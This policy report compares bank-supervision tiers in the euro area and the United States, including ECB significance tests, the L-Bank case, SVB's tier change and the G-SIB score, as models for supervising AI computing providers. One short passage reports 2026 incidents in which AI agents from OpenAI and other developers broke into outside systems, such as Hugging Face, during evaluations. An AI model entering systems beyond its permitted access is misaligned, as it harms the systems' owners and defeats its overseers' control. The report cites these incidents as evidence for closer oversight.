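| National importance | Its assets exceed 20 percent of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion |
| Cross-border activity | It has more than €5 billion in assets and subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and over 20 percent of its assets or liabilities cross borders |
| Public assistance | It has asked for or received money directly from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund |
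| Rank | It is one of the three most significant banks in its country |

Most significant banks are classified as such because of their size. Of the 111 significant banks in the statistics for the third quarter of 2025, 95 had at least €30 billion in assets, according to the ECB (2025). The other 16 had either met a different criterion or fallen below that threshold and not yet been reclassified.

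The tests for national importance and rank matter most in small countries. Revolut's European holding company is significant because its assets exceed both €5 billion and 20 percent of Lithuania's GDP. In Germany, a bank of the same size would be far below the cutoff. The rank test ensures that the ECB directly supervises some banks in every participating country, however small its banking system.

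The GDP test and the top-three test don't need indexing, because the first moves with the economy and the second ranks banks by size. The €30 billion cutoff is a fixed sum, so inflation lowers its real value, as it does for the American cutoffs.

The ECB can also depart from the tests by taking over direct supervision of a less significant bank at any time if it thinks this is necessary for consistently high standards. It used this power for Revolut before the company met the test for national importance. In the 2025 review, it used the same power to keep supervising AB Artea bankas, another Lithuanian bank, which no longer qualified as significant on the ground of being one of the country's top three.

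Conversely, a bank that meets a test can stay with its national authority if "particular circumstances" justify it. *List of banks in the euro area* shows five such entities, including companies in the Euroclear group, which settles securities trades. Settlement companies already have specialised rules and supervisors, which probably explains the exception.

### Entering quickly and leaving slowly

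A bank can become significant at any time, but it loses that status only after it has met none of the criteria for three years in a row, The Malta Independent (2014) reported as the system was starting up. The German arm of the Swedish bank SEB and an Austrian cooperative holding company lost the status this way in 2017 (ECB, 2017), and the Irish bank Permanent tsb did in 2018.

A bank can come under direct ECB supervision very quickly after a takeover. CREDITAS B.V. came under direct supervision on 11 June 2026 because it had bought control of MeDirect, a Malta-based banking group already classified as significant, according to the ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026). The ECB can also act before a bank has grown. In 2018 it classified Barclays Bank Ireland as significant because the bank was about to take on business that Barclays was moving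 out of Britain before Brexit. The Irish central bank had asked for the change (ECB, 2018).

The ECB takes longer to respond to ordinary growth. It checks every bank once a year, using figures for the end of the previous year, and a change of status usually takes effect the following January. The 2025 review used balance sheets from 31 December 2024, and any new supervision would have begun on 1 January 2026. Few banks grow enough in twelve months for this delay to matter, but a company that doubled every nine months, as CoreWeave recently did, would be two and a half times as large by the time the new supervision began. The Barclays case is a better model for such a company, since CoreWeave's signed contracts show roughly how much it is about to grow.

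The three-year wait before a bank leaves the upper tier is sensible when changing tier also means changing supervisor. The outgoing team takes years of knowledge about the bank with it, and the wait avoids repeating the handover whenever a balance sheet moves from €31 billion to €29 billion and back. It also stops a bank from escaping by shrinking for a single reporting date. The drawback is that banks that have really become smaller keep a permanent team for three years after they stop needing one. Among computing companies, the rule would rarely affect anyone while the whole industry was growing. It would matter if an operator went bankrupt and sold its chips, but a supervisor would presumably want to supervise the chips' new owner instead of spending three years supervising a company that no longer had any.

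### Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg v ECB

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank) is a development bank wholly owned by a German state. It lends for purposes such as housing and small business. The ECB classified L-Bank as significant because it had more than €30 billion in assets. L-Bank sued, arguing that its business carried so little risk that supervision by the German authorities would be enough to protect financial stability, and that these were particular circumstances the regulation allows for.

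Under the regulation, the exception applies only where the circumstances make it "inappropriate" to classify a bank as significant, given the system's aims and especially the need for consistently high standards. *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, an analysis by the German think tank cep, explains that the ECB has to interpret the exception strictly. The ECB did not consider L-Bank's public ownership and special legal status enough to justify the exception.

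The EU's General Court agreed with the ECB in May 2017. L-Bank had argued that national supervision would be sufficient, but the court held that it had to show that national authorities would achieve the system's aims better than the ECB would, which L-Bank hadn't tried to do. A bank can hardly ever pass this test, because governments gave the ECB its supervisory role partly out of doubt that national authorities were strict enough with their own banks.

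The court also held that national authorities have no independent right to supervise smaller banks. When they supervise less significant banks, they are carrying out, in a decentralised way, a task that belongs exclusively to the ECB, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) put it in announcing the judgment. The burden of justification therefore fell on L-Bank, which wanted to leave the ECB's supervision, rather than on the ECB.

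According to *The judgement in the case of L-Bank is unsatisfactory*, the legal scholar Tröger objected to the court's reasoning. L-Bank appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in May 2019 (*Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg*, 2019). That same month, however, the EU amended its banking directive to exempt L-Bank and several other German development banks by name, and the ECB stopped supervising L-Bank that summer.

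Large computing companies would probably make the same argument as L-Bank. Meta, for example, could point out that it has a huge computing fleet but no cloud customers to check. If the exception were as narrow as the ECB's, Meta would stay in the top tier anyway. A narrow exception would spare the supervisor a long argument with every large company about how risky it is. But it would also put permanent teams at some firms that don't need them, and give those firms a reason to lobby for an exemption in the law itself.

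### The grades within each group

A bank's significance determines who supervises it but indicates little about how much work the supervisor does. To set that amount of work, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, sorts banks into four categories. The categories apply to the supervisory review, in which a supervisor assesses a bank's business model, management, capital and access to cash, and scores the bank from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The table shows the minimum work required for each category from 1 January 2027, under the EBA's *Guidelines (revised) on common procedures and methodologies* (2026).

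| Category | Typical bank | Full evaluation | Contact with directors and senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Every year | Continuous |
| 2 | Medium to large, with several business lines or sizeable foreign business | Every 2 years | Continuous |
| 3 | Small to medium, with few business lines | Every 3 years | At least every 3 years, more often if risk requires |
| 4 | Small and simple | Every 3 years, or up to 5 for some | At least every 3 years, more often if risk requires |

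Supervisors also check key figures every quarter and write a summary assessment every year, whatever the category. The full evaluation can reuse earlier work where nothing important has changed. In this it differs from an American on-site examination, so a five-year interval in Europe isn't directly comparable with the 18 months allowed for a small American bank.

The categories are a starting point, and supervisors can move a bank up or down to fit its risk. Under the new guidelines, they can put a large bank in Category 2 or 3 unless it is a global systemically important bank. They are also supposed to increase contact with a bank if its risks are changing rapidly, even if its category stays the same. Supervisors can also review many similar banks together. The EBA gives the example of a single study of the business model of all small mortgage lenders, which are likely to share the same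 weaknesses. This method might suit GPU resellers well, since one review of how they all check their customers would take much less work than dozens of separate examinations.

The ECB makes further distinctions among the banks it supervises directly. It uses each bank's size, complexity and risk to set a minimum engagement level, the least work the supervisory team must do in a year. Teams at larger or riskier banks plan more reviews and meetings beyond this minimum. The ECB has also begun to spread its assessments over several years, so that a team can look closely at a few subjects each year and update the rest. In 2025 it spread out 75 percent of the elements of the review in this way.

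Supervisors classify some less significant banks as high-impact, because their failure would do real damage in their home country, and some as high-risk. National authorities have to tell the ECB in advance about important decisions concerning these banks, so that it can comment. The ECB and the national authorities also look for smaller banks that are growing quickly in their main businesses. A computing supervisor would need to run a similar search among neoclouds, and to do so more often.

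### Small and non-complex institutions

The bottom category includes every bank that meets the EU's definition of a "small and non-complex institution". The bank's assets must average no more than €5 billion over the previous four years, though a country can set a lower limit. The bank must also do little trading, hold few derivatives, do more than three quarters of its business within the European Economic Area, and calculate its capital needs without internal models. A bank that must prepare full plans for its rescue or orderly closure doesn't qualify. The supervisor can still refuse the status to a bank that meets these conditions, and the bank can decline it.

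Averaging assets over four years works even less well for fast-growing companies than the Federal Reserve's four-quarter average. Suppose a company reports assets of €1 billion, €2 billion, €4 billion and €8 billion in successive years. Its average is €3.75 billion, so it still counts as small although its latest figure is well over the limit. The supervisor would have to correct for this by using its right to refuse the classification.

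Banks in this group benefit most from the efforts to simplify supervision. If their risk is low and stable and their margins are healthy, the EBA's new guidelines extend the maximum interval between full evaluations from three years to five, as long as the quarterly figures raise no concern. The EBA (2026) also shortened the guidelines by 30 percent, although a shorter text for supervisors doesn't necessarily mean less work for banks.

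The ECB set out reforms in *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025). They include quicker approvals, shorter inspections and, in 2026, a review of how it and the national authorities treat less significant banks, especially the small and simple ones. The review covers how often and how deeply supervisors should assess these banks, and what stress tests the banks should face. The ECB can make these changes under existing law. A task force of its Governing Council has made separate recommendations that would need legislation.

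Some small banks want more proportionality. *Simplification of regulations for small banks* (2026), by the Polish association of cooperative banks (KZBS), compares the EU with Switzerland, Britain and the United States, which have simpler regimes for banks with assets of up to 15 billion francs, £20 billion and $10 billion respectively. All three limits are well above the EU's €5 billion. The association is right that the EU's limit is low, but it represents the banks that would benefit from a higher one, and the limits aren't quite comparable because each regime has its own conditions. A Swiss bank, for instance, has to apply and must have plenty of capital and cash.

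The main objection is that many of these banks are not in especially good shape. According to the ECB, the share of bad loans at less significant banks has been rising again, and a sizeable number of these banks still carry loans that went bad many years ago. The ECB wants simpler supervision only if the sector stays as resilient as it is now. Although a single small bank can do little harm, hundreds of lenders with similar loans can get into trouble together, and supervisors who visit each bank less often may notice the problem later.

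Lighter supervision also depends on good data, which small banks have to supply. A&O Shearman's *Amending Regulation on the reporting of supervisory financial information under SSM* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the ECB adopted a regulation that lets it collect more information from less significant banks with €3 billion or less in assets, so that it can compare their reviews. The extra reporting is awkward because the ECB was in the middle of a drive to simplify supervision, but without it a supervisor probably could not safely stay away for five years. A computing supervisor that wanted to leave small providers alone between rare visits would face the same trade-off.

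### How the design differs from the American tiers

The euro area starts continuous supervision of banks at a much smaller size than the United States does. The Federal Reserve assigns dedicated teams to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, while the ECB does so from €30 billion. Of the 111 significant banks in the ECB's 2025 statistics, 63 had less than €100 billion. A bank of CoreWeave's size would be too small for a dedicated team in the United States but would have a joint supervisory team in the euro area.

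European law also uses several independent tests, and meeting any one of them makes a bank significant. A bank with €6 billion in assets can be significant because it is large for Malta. In the American Categories I to IV, by contrast, the risk indicators count only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. A national test for cloud providers would give a permanent supervisory team to a provider that is small by world standards but runs most of the AI chips in its country. That would be useful to a government worried about its own hospitals and ministries, but mostly wasted effort for one worried about who trains the most capable models. Having several tests also makes it harder for a bank to avoid significant status by keeping one measure below its threshold, though a bank just under €30 billion in assets that meets none of the other tests still has a reason to stay below that size.

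A bank takes three years to leave the stricter tier of supervision in Europe and four quarters in the United States. The longer wait is easier to justify in Europe, where a bank that leaves the tier changes supervisor, than it would be for a single agency supervising AI cloud providers, which would only have to move staff from one firm to another.

An American bank can mostly work out its category from its own accounts, while a European bank also has to consider what the supervisor might decide. The ECB can bring a small bank under its direct supervision whenever it thinks high standards require it, but a large bank that wants to leave must meet the test that L-Bank failed. For a computing regulator, the power to bring firms in early would probably be more valuable than the power to release them, because a neocloud can outgrow its tier between annual reviews.

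## The case for setting tiers by firm size

Bank supervisors in America and Europe use several tests, but they start with size, and a computing supervisor would have good reasons to do the same. Outsiders can measure a firm's size, and a growing firm can predict when it will reach a cutoff and hire the staff it will need. Size also leaves less room for dispute. L-Bank, for example, went to court over its riskiness rather than its size. A supervisor that sorted companies by riskiness would have to examine each one before deciding how closely to supervise it.

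Bigger companies can also do more harm, and for one kind of harm the link with size is tighter in computing than in banking. A small bank can lend as recklessly as a big one, but a small provider doesn't have enough chips to host the training of a leading AI model. A common threshold for extra scrutiny in AI policy is a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a provider with 1,000 of them would need about eight years for such a run, while one with 100,000 would need about a month.

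Other harms require much less computing power. Someone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. A small outage can also be serious. When two data centres serving a British hospital trust failed in a heatwave in July 2022, most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, according to the UK government's *Data centres* factsheet.

Compliance also costs small firms more relative to their revenue. Suppose answering a permanent supervisory team's questions costs a company $5 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a reseller with sales of $50 million, and 0.1 percent for a neocloud with sales of $5 billion. Supervising every provider closely would probably drive some small ones out of the market and further concentrate an already concentrated industry.

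That concentration supports setting tiers by size, because permanent teams at the five hyperscalers would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. The British data-centre market is similarly concentrated. According to the UK government, ten operators earn 80 percent of its revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity.

### Where an extra hour of examination does most good

The case for concentrating supervision on big firms also depends on how much each hour of an examiner's time achieves there. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend estimated this in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021), using the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors logged between 1998 and 2014. Their sample has about 770 bank holding companies, all with at least $1 billion in assets.

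Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison can make supervision look useless or even harmful. The economists so looked for differences in supervisory hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in the same Federal Reserve district need more. The largest bank in a district gets more attention than a bank of the same size in a district where it isn't the largest.

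In one study, doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank cut its chance of failing or getting one of the two worst ratings in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For banks that already had one of those ratings, the chance fell by 8 percentage points.

They also found large economies of scale. Supervisors need only about 6 percent more hours to get the same effect at a bank 10 percent larger. The hours grow with assets to the power of 0.6, so a bank 100 times as large takes about 16 times the hours. Supervising 100 small banks with the same total assets as the large one would take 100 times the hours needed for one small bank.

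Nobody has estimated this figure for computing companies. If it were the same as in banking, supervising Google, which had six or seven times CoreWeave's capacity at the end of 2025, would take only about three times as many hours as supervising CoreWeave. The savings could be greater than in banking because data halls full of chips are much alike, or smaller because Google designs its own chips and uses them for many purposes.

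Economies of scale don't settle where the next hour should go. In the model, the value of one more hour at a bank is φ × γ × W ÷ H:

- H is the number of hours the bank already gets.
- W is the weight the supervisor gives to that bank's distress.
- γ is the effectiveness of supervision.
- φ is a term that grows as the bank's chance of distress rises towards one half.

A supervisor with a fixed staff should keep moving hours between banks until this value is the same everywhere.

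Dividing by H, the supervisory hours a bank already receives, gives more weight to banks that receive few hours. In the sample, banks with more than $10 billion in assets received roughly 4,500 hours a year on average, and smaller ones about 300. If a typical bank from each group were equally risky, an extra hour would reduce the chance of distress about 15 times as much at the small bank. The hour should therefore go to the large bank only if its distress would do more than 15 times as much damage.

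Federal Reserve supervisors seem to have given more weight to distress at larger banks. If they had weighted every bank's distress equally, a 10 percent larger bank would have received less than 6 percent more supervisory hours. In practice, hours rose almost in line with assets. Eisenbach and colleagues infer from this that the weight supervisors put on a bank grew faster than its size.

The argument for setting tiers by firm size depends heavily on how fast harm grows with size. For the training of leading models, it grows very fast, because a provider below a certain capacity can't host such a training run. For the misuse of a stolen model, it may hardly grow, which would be a reason to spend more supervisory hours on small providers that nobody has looked at.

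Concentrating supervision on big firms can also increase risk at small ones. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and roughly halved the share of resources devoted to smaller banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift made large banks safer but raised risk at small banks by more, so that the average bank became riskier. That average gives a small lender the same weight as Citigroup, and they don't call the shift a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much more a large bank's failure harms society than a small bank's.

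When distress somewhere demands more examiners, supervisors also take hours from small banks while keeping their attention to large ones the same, according to Eisenbach (2016). A computing supervisor that promises to examine neoclouds every two years should expect those examinations to fall behind schedule whenever a hyperscaler is in trouble.

A supervisor that sets tiers by size should still allocate much of its time within each tier according to risk. Banks with the two worst ratings received more than three times as many supervisory hours as banks with the best rating, but Eisenbach and colleagues' model suggests that the worst-rated banks should have received even more. They estimate that a tilt towards safe banks weakened the supervisors' response to risk by about 30 percent.

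### Who makes this argument about computing

Researchers who want more oversight of AI computing often defend high cutoffs as a way to spare everyone below them. But their cutoffs mostly apply to customers or training runs, not to the companies that operate the chips.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the US government to make providers check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing. They would set the threshold in total operations, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. The threshold should catch the riskiest development while "minimizing imposition on developers not engaged in frontier AI", and the government would revise it as training becomes more efficient. A neocloud with one customer above the threshold would have to check that customer, no matter how small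 the neocloud is compared with Google.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that a focus on the most advanced AI limits the rules to a "smaller set of key customers". The paper comes closest to a cutoff for operators in a note on why the authors expect little effect on competition. Their measures target "only those compute providers capable of supporting large-scale AI infrastructure", along with customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The note doesn't give a figure for "capable" or divide those providers into tiers.

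In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the argument about compliance costs. Organisations with more resources can probably cope with more scrutiny, and "training runs below the threshold would not face the same regulatory burden". Belfield thinks international oversight could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Auditors of the largest data centres could receive regular usage reports, and regulators might eventually inspect the sites. This resembles the supervision of operators, though its purpose is to catch undeclared training runs. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing they need.

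These proposals support a high cutoff for operators only indirectly. If huge training runs are the main danger, a provider that can't host one needs little supervision, but this is an inference that doesn't appear in the proposals.

The AI agent break-ins of 2026 also came from large companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar ones.

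These cases are evidence for watching the biggest developers closely, but weaker evidence for sorting operators by size. Permanent teams at the five hyperscalers would have been inside Google and Meta, but they would have known OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, only as customers. A team at Microsoft or Amazon might have noticed a big workload without learning that it was a test that had gone wrong.

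### Size cutoffs in European and British cybersecurity law

Cloud and data-center companies already face size cutoffs in cybersecurity law. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), which is in force, covers them if they are at least medium-sized. Under the EU's standard definition, that means having at least 50 staff, or both annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Covered firms are "essential" if they have at least 250 staff, or turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most of the others are "important".

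heise online's *Cybersecurity* explains that essential firms face more intensive supervision than important ones and must supply more proof of compliance. Authorities can inspect essential firms routinely, but normally investigate an important firm only after signs of a breach. This is probably the nearest thing to supervisory tiers for cloud companies. However, it covers only cybersecurity and doesn't require permanent teams. It also puts Google in the same class as a cloud company with 300 employees, so it doesn't show how to separate hyperscalers from neoclouds.

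In January 2026 the European Commission proposed raising the upper cutoff. A company would normally be classed only as "important" if it had fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The change would lighten the burden on about 22,500 companies, according to Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package*. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal, and member states would then have a year to put it into national law.

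The word "either" matters for neoclouds because an independent company with 200 employees and €2 billion of newly installed chips would stay in the lighter class as long as its turnover was below €150 million. It could have a very large fleet of chips for most of a year before the revenue appeared in its accounts.

Britain plans to measure data centres by electrical load. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover those with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's needs. Rated IT load is the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The communications regulator, Ofcom, could demand information, enter premises and interview staff, and the government could adjust the scope as technology changes.

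The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The data-centre rules will also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

One megawatt is a low cutoff. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts Britain's total data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts, so a site with one two-thousandth of that can be covered. At the ratio Epoch AI used for OpenAI's fleet, a megawatt powers about 900 H100-equivalents. The British cutoff therefore determines which operators are regulated, and Ofcom would still have to decide which of them deserve the most attention. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that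 a House of Lords committee wants the government to widen cybersecurity regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. If ministers widened regulation without adding resources, Ofcom and the other regulators would have less time for each firm.

Singapore will also leave some sites out. Under a law on major data centres passed in October 2026, about two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need licences (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

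### Assets, revenue, chips or megawatts

These laws measure size in different ways, and every available measure misjudges some computing companies.

| Measure | Main advantage | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | Auditors already check it | Counts Amazon's warehouses; old chips lose book value while they still work; resellers look tiny |
| Revenue | Auditors check it, and it picks up resellers | Lags behind new capacity; misses chips a company uses itself; counts resold capacity twice |
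| Staff | Easy to count | Says little about computing capacity |
| Number of chips | Examiners can count them on site | Treats an old chip and a new one as equal |
| H100-equivalents | Adjusts for the power of each chip | Relies on rated speeds, which differ from performance on real work |
| Megawatts | Examiners can check it against electricity meters | Includes ordinary servers; newer chips do more computing per megawatt; the landlord may control the supply |

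Staff numbers are the worst measure of firm size for setting tiers. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus planned in Northumberland could hold up to ten data centres but is expected to create only 400 permanent full-time jobs on site.

The hyperscalers are so much larger than other firms that the choice of size measure hardly matters for the top tier, except that a test based on cloud revenue would have missed Meta. The choice matters much more among smaller firms, where a reseller might have high revenue and no chips, and a neocloud that has just opened its first site might have thousands of chips and almost no revenue.

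The best main measure of firm size is probably the number of H100-equivalents a company operates, because it most closely tracks what customers could do with the machines. Power draw would be a useful check. If a company reported 10,000 H100-equivalents but its AI halls drew 100 megawatts, about nine times what OpenAI's ratio of power to H100-equivalents would suggest, an examiner would have good reason to visit.

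Any fixed cutoff would quickly become outdated in a fast-growing industry. A cutoff of, say, 1 percent of world capacity would rise automatically as the industry grew. But a company can't calculate its share from its own records, so it would no longer know in advance which tier it was about to enter. The supervisor could address this by publishing the cutoff in H100-equivalents every year, using the latest estimate of world capacity.

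## The case for ranking providers by activity and importance

A cutoff in H100-equivalents treats companies with the same capacity alike, however they use it. One provider might spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over ten sites and rent them out in small lots to universities and small businesses. Another might put the same number in one building and rent them all to a leading AI developer. The second provider could host the training of a very capable model and would be a more valuable target for thieves. On this view, size is a poor measure of risk, and a provider's tier should depend on what it does and how hard it would be to replace.

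Some bank supervisors have made a similar argument about banks. "Community" banks are now those with less than $10 billion in assets. Bowman (2024), in *Building a Community Banking Framework for the Future*, argued that which banks count should depend on their "business model, activities, and risk profile". Some banks below the threshold do complex or unusual business, so their assets may greatly understate their risk, while many above it still make simple loans to customers they know well.

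The speech was about banks, mostly small ones, and Bowman proposed revisiting asset cutoffs regularly, not abolishing them. Bowman also said regulators have been more willing to move small banks into a stricter tier than to move big ones into a lighter one. If supervisors of AI cloud providers behaved the same way, ranking by activity would mostly add firms to the top tier.

### How Silicon Valley Bank passed between tiers

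Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank failed the next day. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

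The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review. For most of that time it was in the regional portfolio, where about eight people supervised it. Its scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

Examiners gave the bank's liquidity the top rating after limited reviews designed for smaller firms. One of their usual measures, the ratio of "core" deposits to total assets, made its funding look stable. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and brokered deposits, but they include big uninsured accounts that a customer can empty in an afternoon. This is the best evidence for looking at activity, because the measure would have been unsuitable for this bank's business whatever its size.

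The bank moved to the portfolio for large banks in February 2021. The Federal Reserve found that the handover had no defined plan. The San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for 12 more staff in March, to make a team of 20, and officials in Washington approved them in June. The regional team stayed in charge until July to finish its yearly ratings. That team had done little to prepare the bank for stricter standards, partly because senior officials worried that examiners would "pull forward" large-bank requirements to a bank still below the cutoff.

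The stricter rules arrived even more slowly than the new team:

| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the starting point for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delays it for this bank by at least three years |
| February 2021 | The bank moves to the large-bank portfolio |
| June 2021 | Its average assets pass $100 billion, which puts it in Category IV |
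| January 2022 | It starts sending monthly liquidity reports |
| July 2022 | It has to run its own liquidity stress tests, which it repeatedly fails |
| August 2022 | The new team issues its first ratings |
| March 2023 | The bank fails |
| Late 2023 | A reduced liquidity coverage ratio would have applied |
| 2024 | The Federal Reserve would have run its first stress test of the bank |

Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have had its first stress test in 2020. It would also have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, and the Federal Reserve calculates that it would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would have met the reduced version. These figures hold only if the bank would have behaved the same way under stricter rules, and the review acknowledges that it might instead have managed its size to avoid them.

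The case is weaker evidence for activity-based tiers than it first appears. A plain size cutoff of $50 billion would also have brought in the large-bank team years earlier. The tailoring rule already had risk indicators besides size, but the bank stayed in Category IV because none of them measured how many deposits were uninsured or came from a single industry. A ranking by activity therefore works only if its designers choose the right activities.

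### The argument that supervisors had enough power already

Others blame supervisors' reluctance to act more than the bank's tier. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners already had considerable tools and should have aimed them at the basic financial risks that brought the bank down. Bowman has since commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the preliminary findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026. The review found that supervisors knew about the weaknesses, or should have known, by March 2022. It also found that they held back because they thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act wrongly, and because it was unclear who could decide. Bowman said the tailoring law did not cause the delays.

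Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee points out that Bowman had voted for the deregulation that earlier government reviews blamed. Those findings also rested on little new evidence, since Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes them as an assessment of three earlier reviews. Starling has since issued an interim report that draws on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, according to McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*

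The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. In May 2021, supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity as strong. By November the new team had examined it and issued six findings, and one of its members told Starling of "weaknesses in all the areas we had looked at". So the change of tier brought in people who quickly saw what the old team had missed. But the new team then had 16 months to force a solution and didn't. When the bank failed, an agreement that would have committed it to repairs had been in draft for seven months.

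Even that delay was partly due to the tiers. The new team considered a lower rating in late 2021, but officials thought it was too soon after the regional team had given a satisfactory one. A computing supervisor could reduce this problem by forming the new team when a provider signs the contracts that will push it past a cutoff, and letting that team set its own ratings from the start.

### How the G-SIB score works

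Bank regulators already have a formula for importance, which they use to identify G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes it in a proposal to amend parts of the system. It has five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score:

- Size is the bank's total exposures, including some commitments that are not on its balance sheet.
- Interconnectedness covers what the bank owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued.
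- Substitutability measures how hard the bank would be to replace, using the payments it handles, the securities it looks after for clients and the new securities it helps to sell.
- Complexity covers derivatives, trading securities and assets that are hard to value.
- Cross-border activity is what the bank owes to foreigners and what they owe it.

These categories contain 12 indicators. For each indicator, the bank divides its own figure by a world total that the Federal Reserve publishes every year. It multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000, then adds up the 12 results. A bank with a 1 percent share of every indicator in a category therefore gets 0.01 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 20 points for that category. Substitutability can contribute at most 100 points. A bank with a total of 130 or more is a G-SIB.

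Here are two invented banks, one a large ordinary lender and the other a much smaller company that specialises in looking after securities:

| Category | Lender's average share | Lender's points | Custodian's average share | Custodian's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5% | 30 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.6% | 12 | 0.8% | 16 |
| Substitutability | 0.3% | 6 | 5.5% | 100 (110 before the cap) |
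| Complexity | 0.3% | 6 | 0.3% | 6 |
| Cross-border activity | 0.2% | 4 | 0.9% | 18 |
| Total | | 58 | | 148 |

The custodian is a G-SIB and the lender is not, although the lender is almost four times as big. In practice, State Street, a Boston custodian, is a G-SIB with roughly half the assets of U.S. Bancorp, which isn't one.

A second formula helps set the extra capital that G-SIBs must hold. It replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and it multiplies the other indicators by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by world totals.

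The choice between shares and fixed numbers would matter a great deal in computing. A score built from shares, like a cutoff set as a percentage of world capacity, would need no indexing. But if every provider tripled in size and took on riskier customers, the scores would stay the same while the danger grew. A supervisor could use shares to decide which providers get the closest attention and fixed numbers to decide how many examiners it needs in total.

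### Critical technology providers under EU law

The European Union has the closest existing case of hyperscalers under financial-style supervision. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, mostly sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology risks. It also lets the European Banking Authority and its two counterparts for insurance and securities markets jointly designate technology companies as "critical" to finance.

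The authorities have to consider four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, given the number of financial firms that use it and their total assets
- how important those firms are, and in particular how many systemically important institutions rely on the provider
- how far financial firms depend on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
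- how hard it would be to replace, because there are few real alternatives or because moving data and workloads would be slow, expensive or risky

The authorities get much of their information from the providers' customers. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and national authorities collect the registers and pass them on. Information from customers would be useful in computing too, because a customer usually knows better than its provider whether it could move elsewhere. Counting subcontractors also helps when a company such as Microsoft rents capacity from a neocloud and rents it out again, because the neocloud could score highly on the basis of customers it has never dealt with.

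The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes four of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) through their cloud businesses. The other 15 are six technology services firms (Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services), three telecoms companies (Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange), four suppliers of data or software (Bloomberg, FIS, SAP and the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group) and two data-center landlords (Equinix and Digital Realty).

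The EU's list omits Meta, CoreWeave and all other neoclouds. This is reasonable for a law about banks' dependence on technology, but a computing supervisor couldn't simply adopt the list. Its inclusion of landlords is a more useful precedent, because CoreWeave depends on leased buildings and the EU's approach allows a supervisor to trace that dependence to the companies that own them.

Each designated company gets one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. A joint examination team, with staff from the EU and national authorities, reviews the company under a yearly plan. The overseer can demand documents, interview staff and inspect sites, including sites outside the EU if the company agrees and the local authorities don't object. A company based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. The companies pay for this oversight through fees.

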